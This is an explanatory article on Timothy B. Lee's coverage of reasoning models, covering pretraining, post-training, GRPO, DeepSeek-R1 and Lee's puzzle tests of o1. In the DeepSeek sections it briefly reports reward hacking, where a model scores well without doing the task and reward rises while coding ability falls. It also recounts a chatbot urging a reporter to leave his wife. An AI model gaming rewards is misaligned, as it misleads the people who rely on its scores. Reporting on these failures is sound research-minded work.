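# Timothy B. Lee on reasoning models and reinforcement learning

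## Lee's newsletter and the change in AI training in 2024

Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who writes *Understanding AI*, a newsletter that explains artificial intelligence to general readers. From September 2024 he followed a change in how companies build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Until then companies had improved LLMs mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. That September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an early version of o1, which had also learned by attempting problems and receiving a score for the results. It wrote out a long series of steps before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. Such systems are now called reasoning models.

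Lee studied computer science at Princeton under Ed Felten and earned a master's degree in 2010, according to his *About Me* page. He then reported for Ars Technica, the Washington Post and Vox. He started the newsletter *Understanding AI* in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *About Timothy B. Lee*, he put in-depth explainers of how the technology works first among his plans for the newsletter. In January 2025 he and the policy writer Dean Ball launched a podcast, *AI Summer*. Ball left that April for a White House job and returned in February 2026, but by November 2026 the podcast's listing named only Lee as host.

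Lee and Ball interviewed Nathan Lambert on 17 December 2024 for one of the first episodes. Lambert led post-training at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that publishes its methods, so he could discuss work that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic mostly keep private.

### From predicting text to answering questions

An LLM reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens, largely from the internet, and predicts each next token. Software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. Lee gives an example in *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, his September 2024 article on o1. The model learns to put "4" after "2+2=" because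 "4" very often follows it in ordinary text. This takes no deep insight into numbers, since the model handles "2" and "4" as tokens, just like "cat" or "the".

Lambert compared a model fresh from pretraining to autocomplete, because it is unpredictable and may not stop when it should. Ball recalled that around 2019 or 2020 he tried to use GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to judge how strict municipal zoning codes were. He had to paste in part of a statute and then start the sentence he wanted the model to finish. He said that even when such a model's output began helpfully, it often drifted until it sounded vaguely like a Reddit commenter.

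Post-training is everything done to the model after pretraining. Lambert divided it into three stages but warned that the big companies interweave them. His own small team ran the stages one after another in Tulu 3, its published recipe for post-training.

Instruction tuning usually comes first. The model still predicts the next token, but the text is now questions with helpful answers, and the model learns the format. It also learns verbal habits. If many of the sample answers begin by cheerfully agreeing to help, the model's answers will too. Lambert said that a very large part of the measured gain from post-training comes from this step. By late 2024 a stronger LLM often wrote the sample answers (his team used OpenAI's), whereas two years earlier people wrote most of them. Pretraining and instruction tuning are both imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples.

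Preference tuning works on whole answers. The model writes two answers to one prompt, and a person or another LLM picks the better one. Software then adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. A newer one, direct preference optimization, uses the same kind of comparisons without reinforcement learning. Lee asked whether preference tuning meant making every token in the good answer more likely and every token in the bad one less likely. Lambert replied that this was roughly right, but that the changes were unequal, and a rare token that mattered may shift much more than "the" or a full stop. The training also depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, which can widen because the bad answer becomes less likely, even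 if the good one becomes no more likely. It is therefore hard to say what a model learns from any single comparison, but over something like a million of them, it learns style. Lambert thought that good preference tuning could make people like a weaker model as much as a far more capable one, which matters when interpreting rankings based on users' votes.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) in a fuller sense, learning by trial and error. The model attempts the same problem many times, and training reinforces whatever the successful attempts did. This requires a verifiable reward, a score that software can compute by checking the answer, as it can for a math problem or for code that comes with tests. RLHF uses an optimizer from this tradition but, Lambert said, leaves out most of what researchers designed it for. He said RL on checkable problems usually improves the skill being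 trained and barely changes the model's manner or its other abilities.

Lambert described o1 as the result of doing this on a very large scale, in every domain where a company can find problems. He cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, that this took about ten million problems. Both he and Ball expected companies to shift spending toward post-training. Ball put RLHF at perhaps 1 percent of the computing power behind a leading model, and guessed 10 or 20 percent for the new kind of RL. Lambert thought post-training as a whole would rise from between 1 and 5 percent to about 40 percent. These were outsiders' guesses, and a month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending only a small amount on the RL stage.

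### A sum in six steps

What o1 practises in this training is its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Lee explains the idea with a sum:

2+5+4+5−12+7−5 =

This exact string probably never appeared in the training text, so the model cannot supply the answer as it supplies the 4 after "2+2=". If the user asks it to think step by step, however, it writes something like this:

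- 2+5=7
- 7+4=11
- 11+5=16
- 16−12=4
- 4+7=11
- 11−5=6

Each of these short sums probably did appear in the training text. An LLM also predicts every token from all the text so far, its own output included, so the 16 on the third line is there to read when the fourth line needs it. One problem that the model could not do has become six that it can. Lee attaches a condition: the training data must contain plenty of examples of long expressions broken into short ones, or the model will not know to proceed this way. (Both uses of "probably" are his. OpenAI does not publish its training text, so he could not look.)

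Lee traces chain of thought to a famous 2022 paper, and by 2024 most models already wrote out steps when a question looked hard. The chains in o1 were longer and cost more, and OpenAI had trained the model to make better use of them. Lambert explained that when o1 takes longer to answer, it is generating more tokens, most of which OpenAI hides from the user. A company could now improve a model's answers by using more inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model, as well as by doing a bigger training run.

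### Why Lee thought scaling had stalled

Lee had come to doubt the older way of improving AI models, which was based on the scaling law. Lambert described this law as a power law between computing power and the model's error in predicting text. The error L falls in proportion to C^(−b), where C is the computing power and b is a small number. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the error by about 11 percent, and cutting it by another 11 percent would take another tenfold increase. The law describes only prediction error. Lambert was fairly sure that this error was still falling in late 2024, but he also said that most ChatGPT users would no longer notice.

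GPT-4 was about ten times larger than the model behind the original ChatGPT and much more capable, and most people in 2023 assumed that GPT-5 would bring a similar jump. Lee doubted this by December, when Google announced Gemini Ultra with benchmark scores only slightly above GPT-4's. He suggested, in what he called a guess, that making conventional models bigger was bringing diminishing returns. Eleven months later, in *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, he wrote that the guess had held up well. By then he could cite reports from The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg of disappointment inside the leading companies.

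He set out the evidence more fully on 19 December 2024 in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its family, for "later this year", then released the small and medium-sized versions and deleted the promise from its website. Google had not released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it had announced more than a year earlier. OpenAI had been training a successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion, and The Information reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

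Missing products are weak evidence by themselves, and Lee gave a more optimistic explanation for them, which was that smaller models kept catching up with larger ones. Anthropic said that its middle-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the older and larger Claude 3.0 Opus on a number of benchmarks, and it charged $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, compared with $75 for Opus. A company has little reason to sell a large model if it can get most of the same ability from a small one.

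### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Opus

SemiAnalysis had made that argument a week earlier, and much more combatively. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it had performed well, "scaling appropriately". By their account, Anthropic then kept Opus in-house to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, and to help score the smaller model's output during training. This produced the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which cost about the same to run as before. They argued that selling a Sonnet trained with Opus's help made more economic sense than selling Opus itself.

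Patel and colleagues also pointed to broader evidence. Amazon was preparing 400,000 chips for Anthropic at an estimated $6.5 billion, which would be strange if larger training runs were no longer worthwhile. They compared the moment to the mid-2000s, when processor clock speeds stopped rising but chipmakers turned to putting several cores on one chip and computing kept improving. Yet they conceded that good text was running short and pretraining was getting harder, and their analogy also implies that one source of improvement had reached a limit.

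Lee said he had a lot of respect for SemiAnalysis, but he thought its account came closer to confirming the press reports than to refuting them. Everyone agreed that Anthropic had trained Opus and held it back. They disagreed only about why. Bloomberg and The Information pointed to poor performance, while SemiAnalysis said Anthropic had a better use for the model. To Lee this looked like "a why-not-both situation". He based his case that performance had been disappointing on prices. OpenAI had just begun to charge $200 a month for the most powerful version of o1, which suggested that some customers would pay a great deal for a sufficiently good model. Lee argued that if Opus or Orion had been dramatically better than the models on sale, its owner would have sold it at whatever price made it profitable.

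This argument is good but not conclusive. Ball pointed out in the Lambert interview that a company that releases its biggest model also lets rivals train their own models on its output, and a high price does little to prevent that. Lambert supported SemiAnalysis on the facts, saying he had heard that the companies had such models and used them mainly to improve smaller ones. But his information was secondhand, and he had read at least one SemiAnalysis article on o1, so he may not be an independent source.

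Part of the disagreement may be about what it means for a model to work. A model's error can fall exactly as much as the scaling law predicts, and the model can still disappoint the people who paid for it. This fits one version of the press reports well. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, anonymous Anthropic insiders said that Opus fell short of expectations "given its size and cost". SemiAnalysis could have accepted that statement with little change.

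Amodei's essay of January 2025 leaves open whether the SemiAnalysis account is correct. He wrote that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors". But he dated that training to between nine and twelve months earlier, roughly the first four months of 2024. Those dates fit the original Sonnet of June 2024, while Patel and colleagues were writing about the October update.

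Orion is the clearer case, and it supports Lee's view. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement that name implied. Lee made the same point in the title of his March article, *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that*. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI later told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", the popular name for the October update. If SemiAnalysis was right about how Anthropic made that update, a small model made with the help of a big one had beaten a big model at coding.

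### What was left to scale

If larger pretrained models no longer brought the large improvements they once had, further progress depended heavily on RL. Amodei thought RL had plenty of room to grow. He wrote that raising spending on that stage from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working towards spending hundreds of millions and then billions. However, he limited his claim about gains to mathematics, coding competitions and similar reasoning.

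Lambert was willing to bet that reasoning behaviour would emerge in many other domains. He told Lee that post-training had surprised people in this way before, as when safety training in English alone partly carried over to other languages. Lee was more doubtful. Talking with Ball after the interview, he said that o1 had succeeded in a narrow set of domains and that he had not seen much progress on tasks like writing a legal brief or assessing a patient. He allowed that practice on mathematics and code might bring some additional abilities, but he still thought that anything one could call artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human ability, was probably pretty far off and would take other techniques as well. Lambert and Lee disagreed about how much further reinforcement learning could take these models, and in December 2024 nobody had the evidence to settle it.

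## How Lee explains reinforcement learning on chains of thought

Lee begins his explanation with an example of how imitation learning fails, which he took from Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* and retold in his September 2024 Understanding AI article on o1. In 2009 Stéphane Ross, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was trying to train a program to play the racing game SuperTuxKart by copying his own driving. Even after hours of examples, the program struggled to stay on the track. Ross drove well and stayed near the centre, so the training data contained almost no examples of what to do near the edge. Sooner or later the program steered a little too far to one side. It was then in a position unlike those in its training data, so it was more likely to make another error, and the errors compounded until it left the track.

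Ross's published experiments support this. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) counted how often the kart fell off a track floating in space. More laps of expert driving did not help the imitator, because most of the laps were very similar. They saw the same thing in Super Mario Bros. The expert there was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the imitator never learned what to do when it was right up against one and often got stuck.

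Lee argued that language models have the same problem. Early in 2023 Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, spent two hours chatting with a Microsoft chatbot based on GPT-4. The conversation grew stranger until the chatbot declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. Lee blamed the chatbot's behavior on compounding errors. Each odd reply feeds into the next, so a conversation can drift further from anything in the training data.

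In a June 2025 explainer in Understanding AI, Lee returned to the reporter and the chatbot and called it "a safe bet" that no training document described such a conversation. A reader objected in the comments that stories about misbehaving AI are common and that the training data includes plenty of fan fiction, so the chatbot may have been imitating a familiar plot. Someone replied that such stories were a tiny percentage of the data and that errors could still compound. That reply is weak because an LLM predicts from the conversation so far, and the share of such stories in all text is a poor guide to how often a conversation like Roose's turns into one. Both explanations could also be true if errors first made the conversation drift and the chatbot then began imitating the plot.

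### Fifty steps with a 2 percent error rate

A long chain of thought gives a model many chances to go wrong. Lee supposed that a problem takes 50 steps and that the model has a 2 percent chance of a mistake at each. Its chance of reaching the right answer is then 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never fixes one. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If the model catches and fixes nine errors in ten, only 0.2 percent of steps leave a lasting mistake, and the chance of success rises to 0.998^50, or about 90 percent. Fixing half would raise it to about 61 percent.

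Lee's calculation also leaves out the way one error led to the next on the kart track. In his calculation, a mistake at step 10 spoils the answer but makes a mistake at step 11 no more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts on its own for T steps. The number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

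With Lee's numbers this limit is 50² × 0.02 = 50, which is uninformative because the task has only 50 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simpler argument with a more useful result. It assumes that the imitator does well until its first error and then gets every later step wrong. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and spoils T−t+1 steps, counting that one. Over 50 steps with a 2 percent error rate, this averages about 19 spoiled steps, compared with one if the errors were independent. Ross and colleagues cite an example closer to an LLM, in which a program trains to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item but must then work from its own output. Their formula gives about 15 mistakes. When errors are rare, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the damage.

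Ross and his colleagues solved the problem without reinforcement learning. They let the program drive, recorded the situations it got into, and had the human expert supply the correct steering for each. They added these examples to the training data and repeated the process, with about one lap per round. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off. They also proved that with this method mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the task, if an expert who took over after an error could soon recover. Written reasoning often meets that condition, since a model can write that a line was wrong and redo it.

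Reinforcement learning shares the main advantage of Ross's method, since the program trains on situations that its own behaviour produces. It replaces the expert's correction with a score, which is much easier to provide for millions of chains of thought but doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong.

### Grading the answer instead of the wording

Lee also objected to what imitation learning rewards. If a training example contains "2+2=4", a model that writes "Two and two make four" is also right. But the training software checks only whether each token matches the example, so it treats that sentence and "2+2=5" as equally wrong. Lee concluded that a lot of the effort in imitation learning goes into reproducing style and relatively little into getting the right answer.

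This fairly describes a single example, but over many examples imitation works better than Lee's comparison suggests. People write sums in many ways but almost never put 5 after "2+2=", so a model learns to vary its wording while avoiding the wrong answer. Lee's own account of how an LLM learns to write "4" depends on this. His objection is stronger for an unusual step in a hard problem, where the training text contains few similar cases.

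Reinforcement learning rewards only the answer, so the model can word the steps in any way. Lee gave two reasons why companies do not use it for everything, the first being that rewards are sparse. When a model has written five tokens of a 100-token answer, there may be no way to tell whether it is on track, and a model trained only this way might never become good enough to earn its first reward. Imitation gives feedback on every token, so Lee thought it was better for early training, with reinforcement learning used once the model gets some answers right.

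The other reason is that reinforcement learning needs an objective way to judge results. Lee quoted Noam Brown, who studied games such as poker and Diplomacy before joining OpenAI in 2023 and wanted to make the methods used in games "truly general". In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself and the rules determine the winner, so nobody has to grade the games. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned partly this way. Mathematics and programming offer a similar advantage because software can often generate problems along with an answer key. Lee suspected that OpenAI had found no such method for language tasks, and that this was why o1 reasoned about language no better than its rivals. His comparison with self-play is limited because a program's opponent improves along with it, while a fixed set of problems becomes easier as the model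 learns.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) confirmed that the company had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but gave few details, so outsiders had to guess at the rest. Lee credited OpenAI with creating a lot of training data that demonstrated long reasoning and with finding a training process that helped o1 learn from those examples.

Lambert guessed at a more elaborate system in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, a September 2024 post in his newsletter Interconnects. He thought OpenAI had probably paid skilled annotators to write out reasoning, and that o1 produced several candidates for each step and rated them before continuing. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview. He doubted the model was any larger than GPT-4o, so he reasoned that something else must be using the extra computing power. He also thought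 a language model would find it extremely hard to correct itself without something to grade its steps. He warned that not all of this was certain.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek released R1 with a paper on how it had trained the model, and Lee discussed it about a week later in Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*. He reported that R1 generated a single long string of "thinking tokens". He thought o1 probably did the same, although some people had speculated that it explored many branches of reasoning in parallel, in a "tree of thoughts". Lee also wrote that R1 could largely teach itself by trying problems, checking the answers and learning from its mistakes, although many people had assumed that such training required a large number of step-by-step solutions by human experts.

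*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports Lee's claim about the single string. The researchers had tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and they struggled to train a model to judge half-finished answers. They had also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and check, and a model that scores steps invites reward hacking, in which an LLM finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. They cautioned that their failures did not show that these approaches could not work. R1 also cannot establish how OpenAI built o1, so Lee was right to say "probably".

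DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at the same question, and software gives each attempt a reward, r. GRPO then calculates an advantage for attempt i:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the two right attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how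 to solve that question.

GRPO adjusts the model's weights to maximize the average of this expression over the group:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i) − βD

Here ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Making a good attempt more probable raises the total, but the clip function prevents any further gain once ρ_i passes a limit set by ε (unrelated to the error rate above). D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance.

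GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole attempt, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a successful answer as much as the step that solved the problem. This makes it as indiscriminate as the imitation learning that Lee criticized. It works because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and the difference accumulates over many attempts. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate from a partial answer how good the complete answer will be. Guo and colleagues considered this especially difficult for long reasoning, because the model writing the answer may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO avoids the problem by scoring an attempt only after the final answer.

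DeepSeek's use of 16 attempts per question does not remove the problem of sparse rewards. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed about 15 percent of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, that falls to about 0.16 percent, and nearly all the computing power goes to waste. Lee was therefore right that the model must already be able to produce some good answers. In DeepSeek's early experiments, two smaller models did not improve meaningfully and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

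### R1-Zero and the worked examples in R1

The passage Lee quoted from the paper to show that R1 could teach itself is about a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason first and then answer. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

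R1-Zero also learned to recover from its mistakes, which Ross's imitator never did. It checked its work, dropped approaches that failed and tried others. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training. This is evidence against Lambert's view that a model would need something to grade its steps. The paper describes a sudden increase in "wait" as an "aha moment", but a change in the training setup may partly explain it. The word became much more frequent after step 8,000, and at about step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, which by itself gave the model more room to reconsider.

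R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released R1 differently. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's chains of thought that had led to correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, an LLM rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model to imitate these examples and then applied reinforcement learning. This model generated about 600,000 further examples of correct reasoning. DeepSeek combined them with about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks for another round of imitation, then did a final round of reinforcement learning.

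Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage, on AIME and on IF-Eval, a test of whether a model follows instructions about format:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the first worked examples | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 after the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| R1 after the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Released R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 |

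The worked examples made R1 much better at following instructions but did little to improve its mathematics. After training on the first set, R1 scored well below R1-Zero on AIME, which the paper attributes to the set's small size. The released R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero. Lee's statement that R1 largely taught itself is therefore fair for mathematics, and even the worked examples came mostly from DeepSeek's own models. But his statement leaves out the people who edited and checked those examples. The paper acknowledges that R1's vivid, first-person way of thinking mainly reflects DeepSeek's choices.

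R1 changed the emphasis of Lee's account. In September 2024 he had described o1's training as a better way to learn from examples of long reasoning, and put the creation of those examples first. By January 2025 he was emphasizing how far a model could get without them. His earlier point still holds in part, because pretraining supplies examples. The January 2026 revision of the R1 paper reports that V3-Base's training text contained a significant amount of reasoning, and that some of the web pages in it included answers written by OpenAI's models.

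Another DeepSeek result makes copying from OpenAI a less likely explanation. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's output. After this training, the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version its makers had tuned to follow instructions. The model had still gone through pretraining, and researchers dispute how much of the ability comes from pretraining.

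Imitation can also teach long reasoning if the examples are right. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47.0 percent on AIME. The same base model scored 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate the 800,000 examples. Guo and colleagues observe that solutions written by people often omit reflection and checking. Such solutions resemble Ross's laps down the middle of the track, whereas R1's chains of thought also include doubts about a result and attempts to recheck it. So Lee's SuperTuxKart story is a better argument against imitating flawless experts than against imitation in general.

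DeepSeek's experience supports Lee most clearly on the need for an objective judge. The paper lists about 80,000 reasoning questions in mathematics, code, science and logic whose answers software could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. For helpfulness and safety, it had to use other models as judges, and it did so only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that using these judges was feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. When DeepSeek trained against the helpfulness judge for too long, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

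## What Lee's tests of o1 showed and which limits lasted

If reinforcement learning helps a model keep a long solution on track, o1 should have improved most on puzzles that take many steps. Lee's tests mostly fit that expectation. He published them in Understanding AI in September 2024, the week after OpenAI released an early version of o1, called o1-preview, and the smaller o1-mini.

o1-preview solved every text-based reasoning puzzle from his earlier reviews. It could tell that three quarters are worth less than 100 pennies and that 9.11 is smaller than 9.9. It also recognized that 40 dice cannot add up to 250 and that a car full of helium stays on the ground. Lee called it easily the biggest jump in reasoning since the original GPT-4, and he had trouble inventing puzzles that it couldn't solve.

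### Wedding guests and marbles

One harder puzzle came from an article Lee had written the previous December. Fifteen wedding guests must sit at five tables of three, and eight of them have named people they don't want to sit with. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's training, filled three tables and still had Henry, Louise and Margaret to seat. No two of those three could share a table, and only two tables were left. GPT-4o should have gone back and moved people, but it filled the last two tables anyway and broke the rules. o1 thought for 35 seconds and produced a correct seating plan. OpenAI's running summary of o1's hidden reasoning showed the model rearranging one table because Louise's preferences complicated the next.

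Lee described the puzzle as NP-hard, meaning that it has no known efficient algorithm, and said that only trial and error would work. But the term describes how the difficulty grows with the number of guests, and 15 guests can sit in only about 1.4 million ways, all of which an ordinary computer could check quickly. The puzzle was still a good test of whether a model could abandon a bad start.

To test the models on longer problems, Lee had GPT-4o write a script that generated stories about people moving marbles between coloured jars. Someone might put four marbles into the blue jar, then someone else might move half of them to the purple one. The model had to give the number of marbles in each jar at the end. GPT-4o could handle about 50 steps but not 70. Both o1 models could handle up to 200 but made many mistakes at 250.

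All the models used the same method, going line by line and keeping a tally for each jar, but they differed in how long they could continue without a mistake. A modest drop in the error rate could explain that difference. Lee gave no success rates, but if GPT-4o had a 50 percent chance of solving a 60-step story and o1 had the same chance on a 225-step one, GPT-4o would make a mistake on about 1.1 percent of steps and o1 on about 0.3 percent, assuming errors were independent. A commenter on the article found a similar improvement in long multiplication. GPT-4o could multiply two-digit and sometimes three-digit numbers, while o1 could usually manage five digits but not six.

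### A closed street and an illegal chess move

Lee found two kinds of problem that o1 failed to solve. In the first, a city has seven north-south streets, numbered from First in the west to Seventh in the east, and seven east-west streets, lettered from A in the north to G in the south. Third Street is closed north of F, so cars cannot cross it on A, B, C, D or E. E Street is closed between Third and Sixth, so cars cannot cross it on Fourth or Fifth. The model must find the shortest route from Second and B to Fourth and B.

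o1 went four blocks south to F, two blocks east to Fourth and four blocks north to B. That is ten blocks, but the last leg crosses E Street on Fourth, which the puzzle forbids. A legal route must go south at least to F to get past Third Street, and then east at least to Sixth to get back north across E. The shortest is therefore four blocks south on Second, four east on F, four north on Sixth and two west on B, or 14 in all. GPT-4o gave the same illegal route as o1.

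The second problem was a chess opening in which White moves the queen to g6, where either of two black pawns can take it. GPT-4o suggested taking it. o1-preview said that the pawn on g7 could capture the queen directly in front of it, although pawns capture only diagonally. It then recommended that this pawn capture a piece on h6, where there was none. Lee found that in other positions, too, GPT-4o usually suggested legal moves, while o1-preview often suggested illegal ones. He guessed that GPT-4o was matching the sequence of moves to games in its training data, while o1 was analysing the board badly.

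Lee attributed both failures to LLMs having no effective way to represent two-dimensional space in a one-dimensional sequence of tokens, and nothing like a person's sketch on paper. When he gave the models a chessboard drawn in text characters, o1-preview still chose an illegal move. A reader noticed that the board printed in the article lacked two pawns. Without them, GPT-4o's answer would have been about as good as taking the queen. But o1-preview's move, a knight on f6 capturing on the next square, is illegal with or without the pawns.

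The street puzzle is weaker evidence for this explanation than the chess position. The rule that no car may cross E Street on Fourth is written out in the puzzle, so o1 could have rejected its route by checking each leg against the rules, without picturing a map. Another reader pointed out that most people would also fail such puzzles without paper. A third offered a Sudoku as evidence that o1 could handle grids, but someone checked the solution and found two 9s in the right-hand column.

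### What Lee concluded

Lee was impressed, but he noticed that each of his puzzles could be solved using only the information in a short statement. Real work is messier, because people have to draw on decades of accumulated knowledge, remember a conversation from months ago, or work out what to read and whom to ask. He did not think OpenAI was close to mastering such problems.

One reason was the context window, the most text a model can consider at once. The largest in public models was 2 million tokens, far less information than a person takes in over a lifetime. But Lee thought a model's ability to use the text mattered more. His 250-step marble story fitted easily into o1-preview's window of 128,000 tokens, but the model still lost track. He suspected that it would have done worse with ten irrelevant sentences for every relevant one. People forget most of a book's details but remember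 its main ideas, which LLMs did not seem to do. Lee concluded that the models were "still quite far from human-level intelligence".

One reader thought even this too generous, and in the comments at Understanding AI called the gains "minor improvements" at language puzzles and asked what they were good for. Lee almost certainly wrote the reply, because the reader answered it by praising "my favorite piece of yours". According to the reply, such things are hard to calibrate, but three years earlier a score of 10 out of 15 on the AIME mathematics contest would have seemed incredible for an AI system, and models were now near human level on "a significant slice of reasoning problems".

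### Two larger tests from the same autumn

Lee's detailed examples were one wedding problem, one street map problem and one chess position, and he did not say how often he repeated each test. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave o1-preview 105 original problems that he and Scott Aaronson had written for GPT-4 the year before. By his count, o1-preview got 90 right. GPT-4 had got 47 completely right using the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, and 53 when it could run code.

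The count of 90 may be slightly too high. Davis describes mistakes on three problems that are missing from his list of wrong answers, and he credited o1-preview with all 12 problems in one group after trying only three. The improvement is far too large for this to matter much. Davis compared o1-preview's performance on these problems to that of a strong mathematics or physics major with Wikipedia and a calculator.

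Most of the errors were geometric or spatial, which supports Lee. When asked what an astronaut on the far side of the moon would see during an eclipse, o1-preview gave the same answers as for an astronaut on the near side. It failed to account for the moon blocking the view of Earth. Yet it did well on the group of 12, which asked whether a trip through three cities ran clockwise or counterclockwise. It looked up each city's latitude and longitude and put them into a formula for the area of a polygon, whose sign gives the direction. The model could therefore answer a spatial question without anything like a sketch.

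ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tested o1-preview on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o1-preview scored 21.2 percent on the public puzzles, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not a reasoning model, scored 21 percent and took 0.3 minutes per puzzle, compared with 4.2 for o1-preview. On a second, non-public set, o1-preview scored 18 percent and Sonnet 14. Lee's "biggest jump" fairly describes the difference between o1-preview and GPT-4o, but on these puzzles o1-preview had only a small lead over Sonnet, its strongest rival.

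ARC Prize also explained the low score differently from Lee. It argued that o1 was good at reusing kinds of reasoning found in its training data and would struggle with problems that required a new kind. On this view, o1's trouble with two-dimensional space was one example of its trouble with unfamiliar problems.

### Chess and spatial reasoning since 2024

Chess gives the clearest record of what happened next. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard, records how often each model's first attempt at a move is legal and estimates a playing strength. These were some of its figures in late 2026:

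| Player | Released | Legal at first attempt (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 99.6 | 1643 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 83.5 | −53 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 92.9 | 148 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 99.2 | 1334 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 99.5 | 1996 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 99.8 | 2243 |

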